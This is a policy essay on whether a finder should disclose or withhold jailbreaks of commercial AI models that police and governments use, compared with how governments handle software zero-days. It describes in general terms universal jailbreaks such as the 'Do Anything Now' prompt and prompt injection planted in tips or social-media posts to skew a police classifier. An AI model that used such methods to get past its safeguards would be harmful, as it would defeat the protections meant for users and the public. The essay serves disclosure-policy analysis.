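# Whether to disclose or withhold jailbreaks of AI systems used by states and other powerful actors

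## Jailbreaks, zero-days and the choices open to a finder

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests, and people outside the companies keep finding ways past the refusals. Police forces, armies and ministries now use several of these models, so a person who finds a jailbreak in one has to decide whom to tell, if anyone. The developer, the state and the people it watches may each want the finder to decide differently.

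In a hypothetical case, a university researcher is testing a commercial language model that anyone can use for a monthly fee. She finds a wording that gets it to answer nearly any request it should refuse. She knows from a procurement notice that the police in her city use the same model to sift social-media posts for threats to public order. She has never had access to the police system, but her wording works on the model underneath.

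Police already do this kind of work. In May 2026, police in the Indian city of Hyderabad launched SOCEYE, an application that monitors social media, according to OECD's *Hyderabad Police Deploy AI Tool SOCEYE for Harmful Content Detection* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Police Launch AI Surveillance App* reports that the pilot version flagged 85 posts about one local incident and 126 about another, and that takedowns followed. In the United States, agencies have increasingly used AI tools on the accounts of protesters, students and journalists, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

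The researcher is now a holder, a person or group that knows an exploit and must decide what to do with it. The police are the operator, the body that runs the system. The people who write the posts are its subjects. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses that word for people on the receiving end of such systems, who seldom have a full say in how the systems are built or deployed.

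### What kind of flaw a jailbreak is

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a jailbreak as extra content wrapped around a forbidden request that gets the model to answer when it would have refused the bare request. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, while a non-universal one works for one request or a few. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal because users could add it to almost any question, including questions about hacking or chemical weapons, and get a reply.

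Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find and then easier again. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that testers had found none in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against its defences, though they did find narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These testers faced safeguard classifiers as well as trained refusals. Developers run these classifiers as separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones, so a working jailbreak may have to get past several models at once.

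A software bug is a faulty piece of code that a programmer can usually locate. A bug that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. A language model learns to refuse from training examples, so no line of code contains its refusals. Training gives it an approximate boundary between what it answers and what it refuses, and CNAS stresses that better data sharpens this boundary but never makes it exact. A jailbreak is an input that falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so repairing it is different from fixing a bug. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and the term applies to both software bugs and jailbreaks.

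With a jailbreak, the person typing is normally the one who wants the forbidden output. Prompt injection lets an outsider interfere with someone else's session by planting text in material the model will read, such as a web page or a job application. The model treats that text as an instruction, even though the user didn't write it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it. It needs no instruction. Albert and colleagues give the example of a photographer documenting a protest, who could alter the pictures before posting them so that face-recognition software is less likely to detect the faces. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates these types of attack. According to the OECD's summary, it lists "evasion" attacks under predictive systems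 that classify things, and direct and indirect prompt injection and misuse under generative ones. Real attacks can combine types, since planted text may itself contain a jailbreak.

### What the finder can do with it

Developers ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the holder reports the jailbreak to the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Other developers have paid outsiders for exploits through bug bounties. In the invented case, the report would go to a company whose customers include the police.

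Full disclosure means publishing the working details without waiting for a fix, and it can be more or less open. When CNAS grades how far a jailbreak has spread, it ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique. Anyone can copy a prompt, but applying a technique takes some skill.

The holder could also tell a government. Something like this happened in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5. US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access, which it has since restored. The company described the finding as a potential, narrow jailbreak for which it had seen only verbal evidence;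 the administration said a highly credible partner had reported it. For the researcher in the invented case, "a government" might mean a privacy regulator, the police themselves or another country's intelligence service, and each would use the information differently.

She might instead share the method with the people whose posts the police read, perhaps through a lawyers' network or a digital-rights group, without telling the developer or the general public. How much this would help them depends on whether they can get anything into the police system, which varies a lot from one system to the next.

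Or she can withhold the exploit from both the developer and the public. She may do this deliberately, or she may just never get around to reporting it. Unlike publication, withholding can be reversed, because she can still disclose later. But she doesn't fully control the secret, because someone else may find the same vulnerability independently, which is called rediscovery.

### Who can get at the system's input

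Every exploit of the kinds above is an input, so it is useful only to someone who can get it to the system.

The commercial model is the easiest system for the researcher to work on, because she can try a wording, read the reply and try another. Anthropic gives users worldwide this kind of access to Fable 5. A successful exploit gives her whatever the safeguards were holding back, and it may also reveal something about the system. Albert and colleagues mention techniques for testing whether a particular photograph was in a face-recognition system's training data, which might help the person in it bring a court case, and for working out whether a closed credit-scoring model relies on race or gender. The exploit doesn't give her control over other people's sessions, so a jailbreak she types into her own chat window changes no label in the police system.

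State bodies and their contractors sometimes use the same public chatbots as everyone else. OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT for help with promotional materials and project plans for a social-media listening tool, purportedly for a government client. Such users typically wanted help designing monitoring tools and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. If a safeguard blocks such a user, a public jailbreak can help them get around it.

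Many state AI systems process text written by members of the public, who cannot query the systems directly. Since May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used commercial language models to process the tips people send it. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, the model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The summary gives analysts the gist before they review the details. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes another ICE tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. ICE had retired it by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

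An outsider on this route needs prompt injection or an adversarial example. A tip might contain text that makes the summary omit the tip's main point or that skews the recommended category. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police launches AI tool 'SOCEYE' to tackle harmful online content* reports that a model sorts posts into high, medium and low risk, and that the system picks out accounts that repeatedly share sensitive material. An exploit there might get a post a lower rating or keep an account off the list. Exploits could also harm the people being watched, since someone could use the same trick to push a malicious tip about a neighbour up the queue.

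An outsider who plants text in a post, however, gets no reply from the police and can't see whether a rating changed. They could practise instead on the public version of the same model, which makes the researcher's discovery relevant to the subjects. Her wording might still work inside a post that the model only has to classify, but it might also do nothing, because a classifying system may never produce the kind of refusal that her wording defeats.

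Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a system contains a model to fool. New York's police department processes public social-media material with tools from two vendors, ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs, and outside bodies have no direct access to them. In its draft policy, the department stated that the tools use no artificial intelligence or machine learning. According to the list of changes in NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026), the department removed that statement from the final policy because a public comment had pointed to the lack of standard definitions for those terms.

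Some systems take input only from staff and official records. ICE's ELITE tool, for example, uses commercial language models to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and DHS states that officers validate the results before acting. According to a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026), the tool maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. The people on that map write neither the warrants nor the queries, so an exploit doesn't help them unless an insider uses it on their behalf or someone breaks into the network by other means.

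Staff are better placed to use a published jailbreak. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) gives examples of what an intelligence analyst could ask a language model about a large dataset, such as who in it holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against ICE. If a developer had trained its model to refuse such questions, publishing a jailbreak would give the analyst a way around the refusals.

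The last two routes can be hard to tell apart. The sheriff's department in Richland County, South Carolina, uses AI to analyse all of its body-camera footage within minutes of upload, according to the trade article *How Law Enforcement Is Using Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Only staff operate such a system, but its input may include anything a passer-by says to a deputy.

### Whose model it is

There remains the question of whether the model that the researcher tested is the one that the police run.

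When an agency's system runs on the same commercial model as a public product, a jailbreak from the public product has a fair chance of working on it, although the vendor's own instructions and filters could block it. The developer's fix for the public product may also reach the agency. ICE's tip processing and ELITE are both systems of this kind. For the tip line, DHS states that the models' providers trained them and that nobody trained them further on agency data. It names the data-analysis company Palantir as the vendor but does not name the models.

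A government may also have a separate version of a model. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was already on classified systems under a pilot contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" instead. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracting, and the company sued. An outside researcher can't check whether a copy on a closed network differs from the public one. It may be a version behind, or the developer may have loosened its refusals for the customer, in which case a public jailbreak might be unnecessary.

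The Hyderabad police's AI platform looks like a system built for a single operator. Tech Observer reported that the police had contracted Blue Cloud Softech Solutions to install the platform, which analyses posts in real time, tracks trending topics and gauges public sentiment. It may still run on a commercial model, since the Deccan Chronicle account of SOCEYE mentions "AI models" without naming them.

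The social-media tool at US Customs and Border Protection is similar, a specialised product from a vendor. According to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, it was trained on data from public social-media and news sites and the vendor's proprietary data, and analysts review the matches it proposes. Outsiders usually have no public version of such a system to test. The exception is a system built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher can test a copy of that model at home for as long as she likes, and the original developer has no control over the copy that the police run.

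### Why software is the natural comparison

Security researchers have argued over nearly the same choice with zero-days, where the finder knows of a flaw that the maker doesn't, and other people stand to gain or lose by it. Anthropic also draws this parallel, citing the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible public disclosure, and the US government's position that such disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. The government still withholds some of the vulnerabilities it knows of, and uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which. A fix usually protects the people who run the software, but in the researcher's city those are the police, not the people whose posts the program reads.

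## How governments decide which software vulnerabilities to keep

A government that learns of a zero-day can tell the software's maker, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's systems. It can't do both for long, because the patch that protects its own hospitals and banks also stops its intelligence agencies from using the flaw. The United States has published rules for making this choice, and a private person who holds a jailbreak can compare her position with them.

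### What a zero-day is worth to a state

Intelligence agencies want zero-days because careful targets patch publicly known vulnerabilities. In a 2017 blog post, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some zero-days for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Police use them too. In 2016 the FBI got into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers with a method it had bought from an outside party. The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a worm that used four Windows zero-days and wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

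The objection to withholding a vulnerability is that other people use the same software as the target. A Windows flaw that lets an agency break into a foreign ministry also leaves a hospital at home exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals the agency's method. Joyce himself opened his White House post, *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, with this exposure, writing that Americans have moved much of what they value onto connected devices that attackers can exploit.

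Agencies tend to divide according to their jobs. OODA Loop, a security analysis site, expects Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security to lean towards telling the vendor, and Defense and the intelligence agencies to lean towards keeping the flaw. But in *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel recall that hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, wanted vendors to hear about some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous.

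### The process under the 2017 charter

American agencies were using vulnerabilities offensively by the 1990s, but they had no common procedure for deciding which to keep until 2010. That year the government wrote the first charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it kept classified. It acknowledged the process in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The intelligence agencies denied the report and pointed to the VEP as evidence that they leaned towards disclosure. But the process had barely operated for most of that time. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, Michael Daniel, said that only the NSA reviewed its vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2013,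 and that it did so internally.

According to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Obama made disclosure the default for any new vulnerability in January 2014. The Trump administration published the current charter on November 15, 2017. Dark Reading (2017) described it as a response to demands for openness that had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

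Under that charter, a vulnerability goes through the following steps.

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a description to the VEP secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to state whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation.
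3. Agencies that disagree try to settle the matter among themselves. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which looks for consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again every year until it discloses it or until the flaw becomes public or gets patched.

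The board has members from ten bodies: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense.

Besides simply disclosing or withholding a flaw, members can warn selected organisations about it, restrict how agencies use it, or tip off the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept, members have one business day to reconsider.

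On the defensive side, members ask how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how much harm could follow and how likely others are to find the flaw. They also ask whether the vendor would fix it and whether users would install the fix. They weigh this against what the flaw has yielded, or could yield, for intelligence, military or police work, and consider whether agencies could get the same results another way. They also consider how relations with industry and foreign governments could be affected if it came out that the US government had known about the flaw. Joyce spoke of eight broad factors, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber coordinator Joyce*. The charter assigns them no weights, but by default the government discloses a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

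Some vulnerabilities never reach the board. Zero Day reports that the exemptions cover flaws bought from a seller under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws obtained from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so other buyers may already have the exempted flaws. Agencies must still report these cases to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. The San Bernardino method also bypassed the review. The FBI said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Healey thinks the FBI should have told Apple.

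The secretariat writes an annual report, which the 2017 charter allowed but did not require the government to share with Congress. Congress has since required the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence committees a classified count each year of the vulnerabilities submitted, disclosed and excluded from review, according to the statute's text on Congress.wiki. The director must also publish an unclassified appendix, under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Reports on intelligence community participation in Vulnerabilities Equities Process of Federal Government*. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides what to submit must tell the committees within 30 days, according to the text published by GovInfo. A president can rewrite the rest of the VEP because it is policy, not law.

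### The "nobody but us" test

The NSA was already considering one of the charter's questions, how likely others are to find a flaw, before the charter was written. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2013 that the NSA considered whether "nobody but us" could exploit a weakness. He gave the example of a weakness in encryption that an attacker could exploit only with acres of supercomputers. If no adversary had those computers, Hayden thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and could properly exploit it.

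The test depends on what keeps everyone else out, which is computing power in Hayden's example but can also be a secret number. Cryptographers have long suspected that the NSA designed a random-number generator called Dual EC so that anyone who knew a certain hidden value could predict its output. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls, with a constant of its own choosing. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that constant with another, which would have let them exploit the same weakness to decrypt traffic if they held the matching secret. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015.

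Often, the only thing stopping others from exploiting a vulnerability is that they don't know about it. Using an exploit risks revealing the vulnerability, because the target may record the attack. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools as early as March 2016, months before the tools leaked, and suggested that the group had reconstructed them from captured traffic.

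Computing barriers may be weakening too. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the algorithms. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If private companies can find such weaknesses, an intelligence agency has less reason to assume that it alone can.

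A jailbreak does badly on this test, since it is usually a piece of text that anyone with an account could type.

### EternalBlue, from the NSA to WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It let an attacker run code on a remote computer without anyone clicking on anything, so a program that carried it could copy itself from computer to computer. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it and had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. This places the original decision in 2012 or earlier. According to Daniel, agencies other than the NSA weren't taking part in the review then, so the board may not have voted on it.

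In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers posted its first batch of NSA exploits, which targeted firewalls from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey concluded that under the government's own stated policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" those flaws. In January 2017, the group advertised a set of Windows tools. The NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14. On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

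WannaCry followed on May 12, 2017. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most copies from running by registering a web address that the program checked for. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government later estimated that it cost the service £92 million. Commonly cited estimates of the worldwide cost range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

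The NotPetya attack began on June 27. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid the malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it took from the memory of infected machines. The shipping company Maersk lost between $250 million and $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

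Withholding was only one of several causes of this damage, though people often cite these sums as its cost. Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so by then the flaw was no longer a zero-day. Withholding by itself left every Windows user exposed for five years or more before March 2017, and nobody has shown publicly how much harm that did. Earlier disclosure would still have helped. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so a patch issued in 2012 would have reached XP machines through ordinary updates. In 2017, Microsoft had to make an emergency patch for XP after WannaCry had begun. Earlier disclosure would also have given most users years instead of weeks to install the fix.

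Poor storage did a different kind of damage, because the Shadow Brokers gave attackers a finished exploit. A report to Microsoft in 2012 would have described a bug, and attackers who studied the resulting patch would still have had to build a reliable exploit themselves. The public still doesn't know how the group got it. Joyce accepted that the government had to guard retained vulnerabilities as carefully as the armed services guard conventional weapons, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. But the published charter mostly covers whether to keep a flaw and says little about how to store one. A holder who can't store an exploit safely has a reason to disclose it, even if the case for keeping it is otherwise good.

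Telling a vendor about a vulnerability protects users only if they install the patch, and sometimes not even then. Slow patching explains much of WannaCry's reach. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for support, although the health service's IT body had told trusts in March and April 2017 to install the patch. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, which let it into machines that had the patch.

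### What the published counts reveal

For years the US government said it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities it reviewed, but did not give the underlying numbers. The first numbers came out in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published a single page he had received from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). That page, *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had reviewed in earlier years and reconsidered that year.

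The 2023 figures do not include the number of flaws withheld. If the government disclosed 90 per cent of new submissions that year, its 29 disclosures of new flaws would imply that it withheld about three. It also disclosed ten older flaws, so it was holding at least ten when the year began, or roughly three years' worth at that rate. Healey had estimated in 2016 that the government kept only a few each year and held dozens in all, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that some experts supposed. The 2023 figures are compatible with his estimate but don't confirm it, and they leave out all flaws that were exempt from the board's review.

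No one can tell how much good the 39 disclosures did, either. The law requires ODNI to report how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, but ODNI said the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. ODNI's duty to publish goes back to 2018, yet as of Zero Day's report it had released only the appendix for 2023.

### Criticisms and the government's replies

Secrecy is the oldest complaint about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed the 2017 charter but still called the process "highly secretive" (*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017). An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public can't learn how often the agencies that hack outvote the agencies that defend, or how many decisions end in an appeal. Wyden's office doubts that even the classified reports give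 Congress enough information for proper oversight.

Joyce replied that there is no stockpile and called the process "not infallible" but rigorous. The design of the process implies a further defense. The government can't describe a flaw it is using without losing the ability to use it, so it tells the intelligence committees in secret and gives the public totals. That justifies hiding the flaws themselves, but it is a weaker reason for hiding how many there are, since knowing the number wouldn't help a vendor patch them.

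The exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements is practical because some sellers wouldn't sell without such an agreement, and the board's members at least learn how many flaws each agency has excluded. Critics worry about the incentive it creates, since an agency that wants to avoid review can buy a flaw on terms that forbid disclosure. The public can't see how often this happens.

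Every voting member of the board works for the executive branch. When a lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016, civil-liberties groups objected that the board had no public representative and no supervision from outside its member agencies. The 2017 version put the National Security Council in charge and gave the public's interest priority, which improved the instructions but added no outsiders. Just Security's *What the White House Needs to Disclose about its Process* had argued that the process needed legislation as well as interagency review. Congress has legislated only on reporting. Britain has gone a little further. Its signals agency, GCHQ, published an outline of a similar process in 2018, and a judicial commissioner oversees that process.

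A more open board would still have to judge how much risk a flaw poses, and Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, knows of no reliable formula for that. Even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines that Microsoft has no record of.

### New channels in 2026

Healey and Daniel argue that the US process for retaining software flaws has to change because AI systems now find so many of them. The process's charter does not appear to have been revised since. Instead, in July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle alongside the VEP. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability findings from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It can't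 order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day or explained how it would protect the data.

According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the executive order behind Gold Eagle told the Treasury to set it up in consultation with several officials, including the director of the NSA. An agency that exploits vulnerabilities therefore had a part in designing a channel through which companies report them. Companies take part voluntarily, and the declared purpose is to fix the vulnerabilities. It is less clear what happens if the NSA learns through such a channel of a flaw it would like to use. According to Zero Day, the VEP covers vulnerabilities that the government and its contractors find or that partner governments share. A flaw that an AI company volunteers doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

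### China's reporting rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required makers of software and hardware to report any vulnerability they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. They must also repair flaws promptly. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

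Few vendors can write and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the state usually learns of a flaw while it can still be exploited. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced for the Atlantic Council how the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. That evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't usually link a particular attack to a particular report.

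The government has penalized at least one company for violating the spirit of the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used by a large share of the world's servers. The engineer reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, as is standard in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

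Under the American process, the government decides whether to disclose flaws it has obtained itself. China's rule gives the government flaws that other people found, with no published procedure for deciding which ones the security services may use. So anyone who reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor is in practice also reporting it to the Chinese state. The same would be true of a jailbreak reported to a Chinese AI developer if regulators treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities under the rule, which its text leaves open.

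### What a private holder does not have

A researcher with a jailbreak also has to choose between disclosing and withholding it, but she has no review board. In the US government's process, the Commerce Department can argue against the NSA and appeal if it loses. Nobody with an opposing interest has a right to be heard by the researcher, or to appeal her decision to anyone else. She also has no deadline for deciding, and no yearly review requires her to defend her decision again after circumstances have changed.

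The board can reverse a decision to withhold a flaw when intelligence agencies notice that someone else is exploiting it. She would get no such warning, because other people's attempts at her jailbreak would show up in the developer's logs, which she can't read. The method could be in wide use for months before she heard of it. She also has less secure storage, perhaps an encrypted laptop and the discretion of a few colleagues, and the NSA had far more protection than that and still lost EternalBlue. State agencies that use an exploit can at least point to a law that authorises them, and they must tell Congress how many vulnerabilities they keep, while she has no such authority and nobody audits her.

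Even a faithful copy of the VEP would leave out the people a police system is used on, because its defensive questions are about the people who rely on a product.

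## How long an exploit stays secret

Withholding an exploit keeps it from others only until someone else finds the same flaw. If that tends to happen within a week, a researcher who keeps quiet protects nobody, because criminals soon have the method anyway and the developer has lost a week of work on a fix. Her silence does much less harm to other users if rediscovery tends to take ten years. The US review board has to judge how likely rediscovery is for every vulnerability it considers, and until 2017 it had very little public data to go on. Two studies that year reported rediscovery rates, with those in one roughly two to four times as high as those in the other.

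### RAND's look inside a private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits belonged to a private group of vulnerability researchers, code-named BUSBY in the study. Outsiders rarely see such a collection, and Ablon and Bogart thought this one fairly close to what a sophisticated state might hold.

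For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart knew when the group had found the flaw and whether anyone else had since published or patched it. Many of these flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016. Averaging only the flaws that had become public would have underestimated how long exploits stay secret, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that exploits stay secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months and half within about five years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

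The holder of an exploit may not be able to predict whether it will last one year or ten. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by type of flaw, platform, kind of attack and whether the source code was open, and found no statistically significant difference in how long they lasted. With so few cases, they could have missed a real difference. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, but there were only a handful of these.

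A rediscovery rate means little without the time period it covers. Ablon and Bogart calculated how much of its stockpile an organisation would throw out if it regularly removed whatever outsiders had made public. With a review every 365 days, the median was about 5.7 per cent per review. With a review every 90 days it fell below 1 per cent, and with a single review after all 14 years it rose to 40 per cent.

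In RAND's survival table, which tracks each exploit from the day of its discovery, 21 per cent had become public after one year and 37 per cent after three. Forecasting from the yearly figure of 5.7 per cent gives a much lower risk. At that rate, 94.3 per cent of exploits would stay secret for one year and about 84 per cent (0.943³) for three, so a holder would have only a 16 per cent chance of losing her secret within three years.

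Both figures come from the same collection, but they have different denominators. The 5.7 per cent is a share of the whole stockpile, including exploits that had already lasted for years, exploits for abandoned products and those whose status nobody could determine. The survival table leaves out the abandoned and undetermined cases and follows each remaining exploit from the start of its life. Exploits also became public at a higher rate early on, about a fifth in their first year and about a tenth of the remainder in their second. The 37 per cent is therefore the right figure for a researcher with a newly found flaw.

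### Counting duplicate reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined software projects' records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two unconnected parties had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, while only two of OpenSSL's 57 flaws had a second finder on record.

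These figures are corrected. The first version, from July 2017, said that 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities had a second finder within a year, as Naked Security reported. The researchers then discovered that Google's automated testing system had filed some of the Chrome duplicates and that some people had reported the same bug twice, and they published lower rates in October. They also dropped the original abstract's estimate that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret.

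Bugs that are rediscovered tend to be rediscovered quickly. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues counted came within a month of the first report. This is partly because nobody gains much by reporting a bug again once a patch is out, so the records cover only the weeks or months between the first report and the fix. They also leave out everyone who found the bug and chose not to report it. For both reasons, the true rediscovery rates are probably higher.

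### Why the rates differ, and what both leave out

The two teams counted different events and studied different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart asked how often a flaw that professionals were keeping secret later became public, while Herr and colleagues asked how often two people report the same flaw to its maker. BUSBY's researchers had built working exploits for their flaws, while the flaws that bug hunters report to vendors vary more in type and severity. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, fit this explanation. Herr and colleagues report that its most severe bugs had a second finder 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next tier down.

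Herr and colleagues still thought RAND's rate was too low, especially the figure of under 1 per cent for 90 days. They pointed out that RAND's sample was small and that nobody else could check it because the data remain secret. A holder whose exploit took months of unusual work can reasonably lean towards RAND's numbers, but someone who found a flaw in an afternoon should expect others to find it sooner.

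Neither study measures how often a rival finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what most worries critics of stockpiling. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, read the RAND figures as a sign that the US government might be keeping about the right number of flaws, but he acknowledged this gap. Foreign agencies may search different software for different purposes, so they might seldom find the same flaws as American agencies. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap could be low or high, since secret searchers might also use similar techniques and find similar flaws.

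Leaks provide rare evidence of how often different parties secretly hold the same vulnerability. Herr and colleagues note that, of five serious vulnerabilities in the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA tools, one had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been patched. That is 20 per cent, but the sample is small and was not chosen at random.

### Whether one repair makes a difference

Even when the rediscovery rate is high, the case for disclosure also depends on how many other flaws an attacker could use. Repairing one of ten exploitable flaws makes a program noticeably safer, but repairing one of ten thousand makes little difference because the attacker can use another.

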